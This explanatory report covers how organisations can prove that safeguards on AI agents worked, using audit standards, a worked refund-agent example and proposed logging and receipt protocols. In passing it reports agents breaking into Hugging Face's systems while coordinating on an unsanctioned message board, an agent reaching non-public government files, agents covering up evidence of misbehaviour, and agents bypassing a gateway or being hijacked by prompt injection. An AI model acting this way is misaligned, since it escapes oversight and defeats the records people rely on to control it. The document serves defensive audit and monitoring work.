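# Evidence that AI agent controls worked: attribution, time bounds and the protection of secrets

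## What makes a record evidence that a control worked

Organisations that let AI agents act for them put safeguards around those agents, and they increasingly have to show others that the safeguards worked. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools, such as a payment system, a database or a web browser, often without a person approving each step. A control is a safeguard meant to prevent, limit or detect actions the organisation does not want. Examples include approval rules, permission checks, blocks on certain commands and monitors that raise alerts. The term comes from accounting, where it covers people and paperwork as well as software. *An Introduction to Internal Control*, a short guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines internal control as the system of rules, processes and procedures that an organisation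 uses to run efficiently, report accurately and obey the law.

Most controls on agents leave traces in a log. A log entry that reads "approved" may be true and still prove little to an outsider. It doesn't show who gave the approval, whether that person had the authority to give it, what they saw before deciding, whether they decided before the agent acted, or whether the agent then did what they had approved. It also doesn't show whether the agent wrote the entry itself, or whether other actions went unlogged.

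An evidence artifact is a lasting record, or set of records, that an organisation gives a reviewer to support a stated claim about a control. Guidance on agents now commonly asks for auditability, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. An ordinary log can be enough for reconstruction, since engineers write it for their own use and already trust the machine that produced it. Verification is harder because a reviewer has to reach her own conclusion without simply taking the organisation's word for the record.

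### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, a retailer's customer-service AI agent handles refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and requests a refund. Each request passes through a gateway, which is software that sits between the agent and the payment processor, the outside company that moves the money. The gateway immediately forwards requests for refunds of up to $500 and holds larger ones until a human employee approves or denies them.

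The retailer wants to show that this approval rule worked from 1 July to 30 September 2026. Those dates are the stated start and end of the observation window, the period that the evidence covers.

| Quantity, 1 July to 30 September 2026 | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 40,000 | Retailer's records |
| Requests above $500 | 1,200 | Retailer's records |
| Of these, approved | 1,130 | Retailer's records |
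| Of these, denied | 70 | Retailer's records |
| Payouts above $500 | 1,136 | Payment processor's ledger |

The processor paid out six more large refunds than the retailer's employees approved. Each might be a deviation (an event where the control did not work as claimed) or might have a harmless explanation, such as an approval late on 30 June and a payout on 1 July. The retailer also replaced the language model behind the agent on 14 August. The gateway applied the same rule before and after that date, but the model determines what the agent requests and how, so the window covers two agents that may have behaved differently towards the same control.

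### What auditors ask of evidence

Financial auditors faced this problem long before there were AI agents. They give an opinion on a company's accounts, and much of the evidence available to them was made by the company itself. Audits of listed companies in the United States follow *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries work from International Standard on Auditing 500, and the Irish audit regulator, IAASA, publishes the Irish version as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023). Both standards concern financial reporting. A refund agent can fall under them directly, since refunds reduce the revenue that a company reports. For an agent that edits code or answers email, they can serve as a model but are not binding.

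Under either standard, audit evidence is the information the auditor uses to reach her conclusions, including information that contradicts managers' claims. IAASA also counts some missing information as evidence, such as when managers refuse to give a statement the auditor has requested. The evidence as a whole has to be sufficient and appropriate.

Sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence where the risk is higher and less where the evidence is better. Under the PCAOB standard, though, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Suppose a fault made the gateway write "approved" whenever an approver's session timed out. All 1,130 approvals would then be in doubt, and so would another thousand entries from the same gateway.

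Appropriateness measures the quality of evidence and has two parts. The first is relevance, which is how the evidence relates to what is being tested. Under PCAOB standards, relevance depends partly on whether a procedure tests for overstatement or understatement. In the refund agent's case, a reviewer who starts from the retailer's list of approvals and checks each one for a named approver is testing whether the list overstates the approvals. She will not find a payout that bypassed the gateway, because it is not on the list. To find that payout, she has to start from the processor's ledger and look for a matching approval. Relevance also depends on timing and level of detail. A test in July only weakly supports a claim about September, and monthly totals cannot link a particular payout to a particular decision.

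The reliability of evidence depends on its source, its type and how the auditor obtained it. Under the PCAOB's general rules, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside the company, evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies or conversions. The company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

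Independent sources are preferred because the retailer has an interest in the answer, and one faulty program or dishonest administrator could alter all of its internal records in the same way. The same fault is unlikely to affect the processor's ledger. IAASA also notes that consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered individually. But an independent source must also be "knowledgeable" about the fact in question. The processor knows what it paid, to whom and when, but not whether a human approved the refund, so the reviewer depends on the retailer for that.

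She therefore has to test the retailer's records before she relies on them. The PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of any information the company produced, or to test the company's controls over both, and to evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. Accuracy means that the entries are right, and completeness means that none are missing. A reviewer can't establish completeness by reading the entries more closely, because the log would look tidy whether an administrator had deleted six approvals or an agent had paid six refunds without asking. She needs a count from another source, which here is the ledger. Even then, the difference of six is a net figure, so if some approved refunds were never paid, more than six payouts lacked approval.

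When two sources conflict in this way, an auditor under either standard must do whatever further work will resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of her evidence. A reviewer of the refund agent would have to find out what the six payouts were, even though their share is small (about half of one per cent), because a route around the gateway might also affect payments she has not looked at.

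The ledger is independent evidence if the processor sends it directly to the auditor, but if the retailer downloads it and passes on a spreadsheet, the retailer could have changed it. The US board added a paragraph to AS 1105 for this situation, which applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor must understand where the company got the electronic information and how the company received, kept and processed it. She must then test whether the company modified the information, or test the controls over its handling.

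The international standard is under revision. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) published proposals on 5 August 2026 and asked for comments by 15 December, so the existing text remains in force. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by the Australian standard-setter, lists five attributes of reliability that auditors would weigh: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The auditor judges which of them matter in the circumstances. Under the proposals, information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied procedures to it. On that view, however carefully the retailer keeps its log, it can only produce records that a reviewer is able to test. The IAASB decided against technology-specific rules, so the revised standard is unlikely to contain a chapter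 on agents.

### Existence, design and operation

The claim "we have human approval for large refunds" can mean that the control exists, that its design is sound, or that it operated. Organisations often present evidence of one as though it covered the others. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the framework for US federal agencies known as the Green Book, treats designing, implementing and operating a control as separate tasks. A reviewer should ask for separate evidence of each.

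A control's existence is the easiest thing to show. The retailer can produce its written refund policy and the gateway's configuration file with the $500 threshold in it. Both could be genuine even if the gateway was not running.

Design concerns whether the control would achieve its purpose if it ran exactly as intended. Suppose the gateway compares each request with the threshold separately. An agent could then pay a $900 refund as two refunds of $450, and no human would see either one, even though the gateway worked as designed. Design also includes the time and information that approvers have. At 1,200 requests over 92 days, the retailer's staff decide about 13 a day, which leaves time to consider each one, but a screen that showed the amount and hid the customer's history would give them little basis for a decision. A reviewer tests design by reasoning about the rule and trying cases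 against it, so a long log of past approvals is of little help.

Operating effectiveness means that the control worked as designed throughout the stated period. For the refund agent, this means that between 1 July and 30 September the gateway held every request above $500, an authorised person decided each one before any money moved, and no payout followed a denial. If the ledger contains no payouts for the 70 denied requests, the denials are some evidence that approvers did more than click through.

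Some evidence that is easy to gather is too weak to support this claim. The PCAOB warns that watching an employee handle a few approvals provides evidence only about that moment, and that people may work differently when observed. Asking the head of customer service whether the rule holds is not enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective, and IAASA takes a similar position. A point-in-time report on the gateway's state on 30 September would be weaker evidence for this purpose than a report on the whole period. Similarly, an opinion piece on agent security in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a policy of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task needs, does not prove that the agent had only that access when an incident happened. The piece also recommends that a policy layer outside the model make and record each authorisation decision, as the gateway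 does in the refund example. If the agent kept the record, the reviewer would be relying on the agent's account of its own conduct.

### Detail, retention and exposure

All this gives an organisation reason to record more. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for chief information security officers, recommends logging the identity of the user or agent, the model version, the time, the user's input, the model's reasoning, the data and tools it accessed, its output, any human intervention and whether the action succeeded. With these records, a reviewer could attribute a refund to an agent and an approver, and judge whether the approver had good reason to approve it.

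Much of the list is payload, the content of an action: prompts, tool arguments, documents and results. The refund agent's payloads include customers' names, addresses, purchases and complaints, which sometimes mention personal details such as an illness. Some of the material may also contain a secret, a value that gives access to whoever holds it, such as a password, a key or a session token. If the agent's call to the gateway carries a key and the log copies the whole call, anyone who can read the log can use the key to make their own calls and bypass the control.

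Secrets can be left out of a record without weakening it as evidence, because a reviewer may need to know which key the agent used but never needs the key itself. Payloads are harder to leave out because she sometimes has to judge their content. For example, whether an employee was right to approve a $2,000 refund depends on what the customer wrote and what the employee saw. Omitting the complaint from the log protects the customer but makes the approval nearly impossible to test.

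Deciding how long to keep a log creates a similar conflict. IAASA notes that some electronic information cannot be retrieved after a certain period, so an auditor may have to ask the company to keep it or do the audit work while it still exists. Problems with agents can surface late. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and Services Australia, the agency concerned, was not notified until 10 September. A log kept for thirty days would have been deleted weeks before then. A log kept for five years would still exist, but it would be exposed to theft, misuse and legal demands for that whole time, and each new copy would add another place from which it could leak. TechTarget also advises making audit logs immutable, so that nobody can alter past entries. This protects the evidence, but it also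 means that nobody can remove a customer's address copied into the log by mistake.

### Who asks for the evidence

Customers are the first to ask for this evidence, in the security reviews they carry out before giving a supplier's agent access to their data. They used to ask about policies, and now they also ask what the agent did. Infosecurity Magazine proposes an exercise for a company's own security team that would work just as well for a customer. The team picks one agent in production and one consequential action from last week, then tries to establish from existing records alone the agent's identity, what it could do, why the action was allowed and what influenced it.

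Outside evaluators of AI laboratories need the same sort of records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Such counts are possible only if the messages are kept and outsiders are allowed to read them.

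The law has also begun to require outside checks. The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits. The Illinois act was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to mandate independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), interprets this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage AI risk to requiring them to show that their processes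 work as intended.

This law concerns catastrophic risk, so it does not cover the retailer with the refund agent. It is relevant to agent controls because each developer's published safety framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail.

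The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To limit leaks, the developer may forbid her to copy, keep or remove materials, restrict her note-taking, and make her read on its premises. The public gets a summary and a redacted report. When the developer redacts documents that it publishes under the Act, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits, and keep the hidden information for five years. If the developer forbids copying, the auditor cannot later show a second reviewer the records behind her conclusion.

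The Act calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase its definitions do not explain. Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but it is less clear whether anyone has them for the safety of frontier models. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argued that the statute describes a profession that does not exist.

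## Stating the claim and counting what it covers

A reviewer cannot test the claim "refunds are approved" because it doesn't specify which refunds it covers, who approves them or over what period. The retailer could defend it almost regardless of what the records contained. Before anyone gathers evidence, the retailer should write out each of these parts of the claim.

| Part of the claim | What the retailer states |
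|---|---|
| Control | The gateway holds each refund request above $500 until an authorised employee approves or denies it |
| Agents and versions | The refund agent, both before and after the change of model on 14 August |
| Actions | Every single refund above $500 that the processor pays from the retailer's account |
| Enforcement points | The gateway, where the rule takes effect |
| Period | 1 July to 30 September 2026, by date of payout |
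| Left out | The 38,800 requests for $500 or less, and refunds given as store credit |

The claim is that between 1 July and 30 September 2026 the processor paid no refund above $500 unless an authorised employee had first approved it through the gateway. One such refund paid without that approval would disprove the claim.

Some of these choices change the answer. The claim covers single refunds, so it leaves out a large refund that the agent splits into small ones. A claim about the total refunded on each order would include it. The payout date decides whether a refund falls in the period, so one approved on 30 June and paid on 1 July is counted. The retailer should also count the weeks before and after 14 August separately, because a fault introduced with the second model would look about half as frequent in a figure for the whole quarter.

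The claim is about money leaving an account, but most of the retailer's records cover earlier events at the gateway. Several steps must succeed after those events before money leaves the account.

### From decision to effect

*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) sets out what those things are. It is an Internet-Draft, which is a working paper and not a standard. Anyone may submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops technical standards for the internet. Its one author is an independent researcher, and the current version expires on 8 March 2027. The only software built on its ideas so far is his own partial implementation, so the case for the draft rests on its reasoning rather than on a record of use.

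The draft covers instructions that restrain an agent, such as stop, suspend, revoke or cancel. An employee's denial of a refund is one of these, because it cancels something the agent has asked to do. Abak lists seven separate facts about such an instruction, which fall into five main links:

1. Decision: an employee denies a $700 refund on the approval screen.
2. Dispatch: the approval system sends the denial towards the gateway.
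3. Receipt: the gateway reads the denial and matches it to the one sent.
4. Enforcement: the gateway cancels the refund request, or refuses to.
5. Observed effect: someone checks and finds that the refund did not reach the processor.

Evidence for one link does not establish a later one unless someone has specified and verified a connection between them. For example, the approval system might save the employee's decision in its database and crash before sending anything. Abak counts an instruction as dispatched only once it crosses the last boundary that the sender controls, so an instruction waiting in a queue inside the sender's own program does not count. If the instruction fails before crossing that boundary, the sender should record the failed attempt.

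A message can get lost or arrive twice after it is sent. Many systems also pass messages through a broker, a program that stores and forwards them, and a reply of "accepted" from the broker shows only that the broker accepted the message. To show receipt, the retailer ordinarily needs a record from the gateway, made after the gateway has read the instruction and matched it. The match depends on an identifier that stays the same along the whole path and on a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that changes if the data change. Without the hash, nobody would notice if a message arrived with the right identifier but different content.

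After receiving a denial, the gateway may apply it, refuse it, or process it without changing anything, for example because the customer has already withdrawn the request. The gateway may also be unable to determine which of these happened. Abak requires the record to distinguish these four outcomes and forbids assuming that the gateway applied an instruction just because no evidence shows otherwise.

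A record that the gateway applied the denial is still the gateway's own report. To corroborate it, someone else has to check a stated fact over a stated period, such as whether the refund reached the processor before the end of September. Abak defines an observer as independent only if neither the sender nor the enforcement point controls it, and a different service name or signing key doesn't prove this. The processor's ledger could meet this test for the retailer's 70 denials.

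Information can also disappear between the gateway and the reviewer. Suppose the gateway distinguishes requests an employee denied from requests that expired because nobody looked at them, but the file that reaches the reviewer labels both as "denied". Some of the 70 denials would then not show that employees think before they decide. Under the draft, any system that passes records along must preserve such differences or mark the result as uncertain.

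### One stop instruction, three enforcement points

A denial has to reach only the gateway, but some controls have to work in several places. Suppose an employee notices the refund agent promising money to people who have never ordered anything, and sends a stop instruction to three enforcement points. The gateway should refuse further refund requests from the agent. The runtime, the program that runs the model and its tools, should end the conversations in progress. The scheduler, which starts new agent sessions during the day, should stop starting them. The gateway and the runtime confirm the instruction, but no confirmation ever comes from the scheduler.

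The retailer sent the same instruction to the gateway and the scheduler, but the gateway's confirmation is not evidence about the scheduler. Abak therefore counts each pair of an instruction and an enforcement point that must receive it as one delivery obligation, and a report must give every obligation exactly one of seven dispositions.

| Disposition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A matching record exists from the right enforcement point |
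| Explicit failure | A positive record shows that this attempt failed, for example because the network rejected it |
| Unconfirmed | No matching record was available at the cutoff, the time when the count closed |
| Substitution | The sender's record and the receiver's record have different content |
| Conflict | Records contradict each other and the rules cannot settle which is right |
| Invalid | The instruction or a required record is malformed, fails verification or lacks a required link |
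| Indeterminate | The evidence falls short for another reason, such as an enforcement point that nobody can identify |

In the draft's notation, I is the set of instructions in the period, T_i is the set of enforcement points that instruction i must reach, and O is the resulting set of obligations. Vertical bars mean "the number of".

```
O = { (i, t) : i in I and t in T_i }

|O| = confirmed + explicit failure + unconfirmed + substitution
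      + conflict + invalid + indeterminate
```

One instruction with three enforcement points creates three obligations, one for each point. Two are confirmed, one is unconfirmed, and the other five categories are empty, so the sum is 3 = 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.

A separate equation covers R, the set of records that come back from the enforcement points:

```
|R| = matched + orphan + duplicate + invalid
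```

An orphan is a record that matches no expected obligation. Duplicates matter more here because one can hide a missing confirmation. If the runtime confirmed twice after a brief network fault, the retailer would have three confirmations for three enforcement points, and an engineer who compared only those totals would conclude that the agent had stopped. Sorting the records gives 3 = 2 + 0 + 1 + 0, with one duplicate and no confirmation from the scheduler.

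The last equation counts the instructions themselves:

```
|I| = instructions with obligations + instructions with none
```

In this case the equation is 1 = 1 + 0. It is useful when an instruction has no target, such as a stop order for an agent with no sessions running. That instruction adds no obligations, so a report could omit it and the first sum would still balance. Abak requires the report to list it anyway, with the rule that left it without a target.

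Delivery is only part of the result for each enforcement point. A fuller report on the stop instruction might look like this:

| Enforcement point | Delivery | Enforcement | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Confirmed | Applied | Ledger contains no agent refunds sent in the next 24 hours |
| Runtime | Confirmed | Applied | Unknown |
| Scheduler | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown |

The retailer can say that two of the three enforcement points confirmed the instruction, but not that the agent stopped. Under the draft, the overall result is inconclusive, because a pass requires every obligation to succeed and a fail requires at least one positive finding of failure. Abak keeps this result separate from a grade for how well the evidence supports the claim made to the reviewer.

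The stop also has no effect on earlier actions. If the gateway sent a refund to the processor at 10:04 and applied the stop at 10:05, both records are true. The stop does not reverse the payment, and nobody may relabel the refund as blocked.

If the scheduler's confirmation arrives the next morning, a new count can change the disposition to confirmed. The earlier report should stay on file with its cutoff, since it was correct about what the retailer knew that day. If the retailer resends the instruction before the confirmation arrives, it should link the attempts, because using a new identifier each time without linking them can hide repeated delivery failures.

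### Silence and negative observations

The lack of a response from the scheduler has many possible explanations. The instruction may never have arrived. It may have arrived but the confirmation was lost, or the scheduler may have recorded it under the wrong identifier, or an administrator may have deleted the record. The scheduler cannot send a notice about an instruction it never received, so the retailer cannot tell these cases apart.

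A reviewer can learn more from a negative observation, which is a record that someone looked for a particular thing from a particular place, up to a particular time, and did not find it. For example, the system that sent the stop instruction could record that by 10:20 on its own clock, fifteen minutes after dispatch, it had received no matching confirmation from the scheduler. This shows the reviewer that a reply was due by a deadline and that the system checked for it, but not whether the instruction reached the scheduler, so the obligation stays unconfirmed. If the network had rejected the message and the sender had recorded the rejection, the reviewer would have a record of an explicit failure, though only for that attempt.

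Auditors meet the same difficulty when they ask a company's customers to confirm what they owe. A positive confirmation request calls for a reply in every case, while a negative request calls for one only if the customer disagrees. With a negative request, the auditor therefore cannot tell a customer who agrees from one who never opened the letter. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the US standard on confirmations, negative requests alone do not provide sufficient evidence, but they may supplement other work, for example where the auditor has good reason to expect few disagreements. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC, 2023) prohibited negative requests after its enforcement work found that some auditors relied on them too heavily.

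The retailer would make the same mistake if it argued that the approval rule must have held because nobody complained. A customer who wrongly receives $800 has little reason to report it.

When a positive request gets no answer, the PCAOB requires the auditor to follow up and, if that fails, to test the item another way. A reply by telephone alone counts as no response. The retailer could do the same with the scheduler by querying it again and then checking whether any new agent session started after the stop.

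Abak and the auditors differ on what to do if none of this works. In the draft, missing evidence leaves a result open and cannot by itself produce a fail. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, an auditor testing a control who cannot examine a selected item should ordinarily count it as a deviation. Abak's rule concerns what happened to an instruction, which may be unknown, whereas the auditor is deciding how far to rely on a control. If a company could avoid a deviation by losing the paperwork, it would have a reason to lose it. A reviewer can reasonably use both rules, reporting the scheduler as unconfirmed while giving the retailer no credit for having stopped it.

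### Counting from outside the control's log

In the stop example, the retailer knew the scheduler was missing because it had fixed the list of three enforcement points before looking at any confirmations. If it had built the list from the confirmations, it would have found two enforcement points, both confirmed, and reported complete success. Abak requires the expected population (the full set of events or obligations that the control should have covered) to come from rules fixed in advance on the sender's side. The report has to state those rules, the period, the cutoff and the expected counts.

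Auditors apply the same reasoning to accounts, and the PCAOB gives two examples. An auditor might start from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales of goods that a company has shipped, or from later payments to find unrecorded purchases. Every item in the population should have a chance of being selected, and the sample should ideally cover the whole period.

For the refund agent, the processor's ledger plays the part of the shipping documents, because a payment that never passes through the gateway leaves no entry in the gateway's log. The reviewer takes each of the 1,136 payouts above $500 and looks for an earlier approval of the same request for the same amount, using each approval only once. Suppose she finds a payout for every one of the 1,130 approvals. The result is then:

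```
1,136 payouts = 1,130 with an approval + 6 without
```

No one could have found those six payouts from the gateway's log, or determined how many there were from the totals alone. If the processor had never paid ten of the approved refunds, 16 payouts would lack an approval and the totals would still differ by six.

She should also look up the 70 denied requests in the ledger. If one of the six payouts matches a denied request, the money moved after an employee had refused it, which is more serious than a missing approval.

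The six payouts may have different causes. One may match an approval from 30 June, in which case the control worked and the reviewer only needed a slightly longer log extract. Another may be a refund that the agent sent straight to the processor instead of through the gateway. That would be a deviation and would show that the agent can bypass the control.

A third possibility is that an employee entered a refund by hand on the processor's website. That refund stays in the count even if the agent had nothing to do with it, because the claim as written covers every refund above $500. Under the draft, the retailer may exclude items only by a rule set before it builds the population, and it must report the rule and how many items it removed. Otherwise an organisation could look at its unexplained payouts and then find a reason to exclude each one.

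Abak's draft covers instructions sent to an agent rather than money sent out by one, such as refunds. For payments, he points to another draft, Emek Can Dogru's Cedulon. As Abak describes it, Cedulon checks money already spent against signed receipts and an authenticated extract from the payment system, much as the reviewer does here. Each result applies only to a stated account, payment system and period.

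### Whether another route exists

The ledger in the refund example likewise covers one account at one processor. If the retailer also had an account with a second processor, refunds paid from it would appear in neither the gateway's log nor the ledger. The reviewer could explain all 1,136 payouts and still not know whether other large refunds had been paid from the second account.

In Abak's terms, she would have a closed set without proof of complete mediation. A set is closed when its members are fixed, so anyone can repeat the count. Complete mediation means that every possible route passes through the control. The equations balance for any closed set, even one that somebody has made small to suit themselves. If the scheduler confirmed the stop instruction tomorrow, the retailer could truthfully report three confirmations out of three while a forgotten copy of the agent kept running on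 a developer's laptop.

Abak therefore requires a report to state the basis for its list of enforcement points. The list is "verified" if the reviewer accepts evidence that it covers every route the claim needs, "declared only" if she has only the organisation's word that it does, and "indeterminate" if she cannot tell whether it is complete. The retailer's list of three is "declared only".

The draft does not specify what evidence would make a declared list a verified one. For refunds, a reviewer could ask the processor for a list of every key and login that can issue refunds from the retailer's account, and check whether any work without the gateway. The list should come from the processor because the retailer may have forgotten an old key. The reviewer could also compare the total refunds in the retailer's accounts with the total in the ledger, which might expose a second processor. A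 quarter with no unmatched payouts would be weaker evidence, since a route can exist without anyone using it. One refund shown to have bypassed the gateway would disprove complete mediation.

Coverage can be well short of complete even at a leading AI developer. According to the broadcaster CNA, outside evaluators estimated in October 2026 that about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. Eligible traffic is traffic that a monitor could have examined, so a reviewer would still need to know how much of it the monitor did examine. She would also need the total amount of traffic from a source other than the monitor, for the same reason that she took the number of payouts from the processor.

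## Recording a control decision so that later changes show

The reviewer counted payouts from the processor's ledger and found six without an approval and 1,130 with one. For the 1,130, she still depends on the retailer's record that an employee approved each refund before the money moved. Someone at the retailer could have added an approval after the payout, or changed a denial to an approval in October. Her chance of noticing depends on which software writes the record, when it writes it and where the retailer keeps it.

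### Who writes the record

Three pieces of software could record a refund: the agent that requests it, the gateway that holds it for approval and the processor's system that pays it. The recording component is whichever of them writes the record. In the table, the operator is the organisation that runs the agent.

| Recording component | What it could falsify | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
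| The agent | Any part of the record, including an approval that nobody gave | Any of its own actions |
| A gateway run by the operator | Any decision, if the operator or an intruder tampers with the gateway | Any entry, and every action that goes around the gateway |
| The service that receives the call | Its own account of the call | Any call it prefers not to report, and whatever it never sees, such as the approval |

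The agent is the weakest choice for writing the record of its own actions. An attacker can take control of it by hiding instructions in, for example, a customer's complaint (prompt injection), and the hijacked agent then writes the account of what it did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) raises this objection to the commercial tools for observing agents, which collect their data from the agent, the program that runs it or the operator's systems. An ordinary bug can also make the record unreliable, because the faulty code writes the log too. An October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* reports that agents have begun to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, so an agent should never have write access to the record of its actions.

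With a gateway, the agent no longer keeps its own record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs that favours this arrangement. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, like Abak's, and expires on 19 February 2027. It sorts deployments into five security levels and allows an agent to keep its own log at the two lowest. From the third level up, it recommends a separate recording component that signs records with its own key. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If a record doesn't identify a recording component, the reader has to assume that the agent wrote it.

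Sharif argues that a separate component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is true of a gateway facing a misbehaving agent, but the retailer does have an incentive because it wants a clean report, and it owns the gateway and holds its signing key. The IETF draft *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) has the same weakness. In that design, a proxy between the agent and its tools signs a receipt for each access decision. The signature shows that nobody without the key wrote the receipt, but it doesn't prevent whoever runs the proxy from omitting or altering receipts.

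Neither the agent nor the retailer holds the processor's keys, so a hijacked agent or a dishonest retailer could not change a record signed by the processor without the change being detectable.

### Receipts from the receiving service

Figuera, an independent researcher, designed a protocol called Sello to produce such records. It serves the agent's owner, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. An agent that calls a service normally presents an authorisation token, a piece of data signed by its issuer that shows what the agent may do. Under Sello, the token also contains the owner's public encryption key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the owner can decrypt. If the agent swapped in a different key, the issuer's signature would no longer be valid.

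A call then goes as follows:

1. The service checks the issuer's signature on the token.
2. It carries out the request or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and the result (success, error or denied).
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key from the token.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
6. It sends the signed receipt to a public log, to which anyone can add entries but whose old entries nobody can change unnoticed.
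7. The log returns a proof that it contains the receipt.

Each receipt is labeled with a hash of the token. The owner computes the same hash, retrieves every receipt with that label from the log, checks each proof and signature, and decrypts the contents. Outsiders can see a receipt's label and which service signed it, but not what the agent did.

Figuera acknowledges that Sello has limits. An agent can avoid participating services and so produce no receipts, which he calls suppression. The owner cannot tell from an empty log whether this happened or the agent was idle. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt, which the owner might catch only by comparing it with receipts from other services in the same task. The log can also omit receipts from its results. If it contains twenty matching receipts and returns ten, all ten will pass every check. An owner could get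 around this by downloading the whole log or by having services send each receipt to several logs, but the current version of Sello does not guarantee complete results.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle. No services issued Sello receipts at the time of the paper, and Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason to. He suggests that regulators might require receipts, payment networks might make them a condition of settlement, or customers might pay more to services that issue them.

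Processing time and storage are unlikely to stop them. In Figuera's measurements on a laptop, a service needed a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, the owner needed 0.28 milliseconds to check one, and each receipt took up 467 bytes. He used a simulated log on the same machine, so the figures leave out network time. Receipts for 40,000 refunds would fill about 19 megabytes.

Sello fits the refund agent imperfectly. It is meant for an owner whose agent runs on somebody else's computers, whereas the retailer is both owner and operator. The service would encrypt the receipts to the organisation under review, which could then choose which ones to show. Figuera sketches a remedy, not yet built, in which the service encrypts each receipt to a regulator as well. Even then, the processor's receipt would cover the payout but not the employee's approval.

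The reviewer needs the gateway's record for that, and the processor's ledger already contains much of what a receipt would. The retailer's best available option is therefore to have a gateway record decisions and an independent source record payments.

### Before or after the action

Suppose the gateway's log contains a single entry for a $900 refund, marked "approved and paid". If the gateway wrote the entry after the payout, it may have paid first and looked for an approval afterwards. To show that the payout waited for a decision, the retailer needs a record of the decision made before the money moved.

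The first version of Sharif's draft, from March 2026, had no way to express this difference. A log written entirely after the fact could follow the format to the letter without showing that a check had prevented anything. After developers who had built software on that version pointed out the gap, he added a field called the record phase to every record. It has three possible values:

- **Pre-execution:** the recording component wrote the record before the action ran.
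- **Post-execution:** it wrote the record after the action finished.
- **Concurrent:** it wrote the record while a long action was still running.

When a gateway denies a request or passes it to a person, that decision must be recorded before any action is carried out. For systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, Sharif requires one record before any action that moves money and another of the result, with a link between the two. The refund agent probably falls outside that category, but the two records would be just as useful to the retailer.

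However, the recording component chooses the phase label, so the label alone is weak evidence of when the record was written. In the draft's own example, a payment agent checks a customer against a sanctions list. The record of that check is labelled pre-execution, but it includes the check's duration of 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before running it. This is presumably a slip in the example, but a reviewer who found it in a real log would have good reason to doubt the other labels. The record's timestamp would not resolve the doubt, because in this format it marks when the event happened, not when the gateway wrote the record.

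The retailer could let a reviewer check that approval came before payout by sending the hash of each approval record to the processor, as a reference on the payment. Nobody can compute a record's hash before its content exists, so if the reference in the processor's ledger matches the approval record, the record came before the payout, even if the retailer's clocks are wrong. This works only if the processor stores such references and gives the reviewer the ledger directly. It also doesn't show whether a person made the decision.

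### Actions that never reach the gateway

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, goes further and makes evidence a condition of acting. In his design, a gateway tests each request from an agent against six conditions, one of which is that the evidence store is reachable, and refuses the request if the store is down. The gateway saves a record there before it lets the action run. In one test, it blocked an action that an agent attempted during an outage of the store. He concludes that the audit trail is complete, because no executed action lacks evidence.

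That conclusion holds for actions that pass through the gateway. Muruaga assumes that all actions do, a property Abak calls complete mediation. If the agent used an old key to send a refund straight to the processor, the evidence store would have no record of it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes another system for recording agent actions and expressly excludes completeness from its goals. It suggests that special hardware could one day prove to outsiders that the gateway runs an unmodified program. That would rule out a doctored gateway, but anyone with a key that works without the gateway could still bypass it.

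The rule is still worth having, because without it an attacker could switch off the evidence store and then act through the gateway itself without leaving a record. The rule also means that an outage of the store stops refunds, but the retailer can probably tolerate that because it handles only about 13 large refunds a day.

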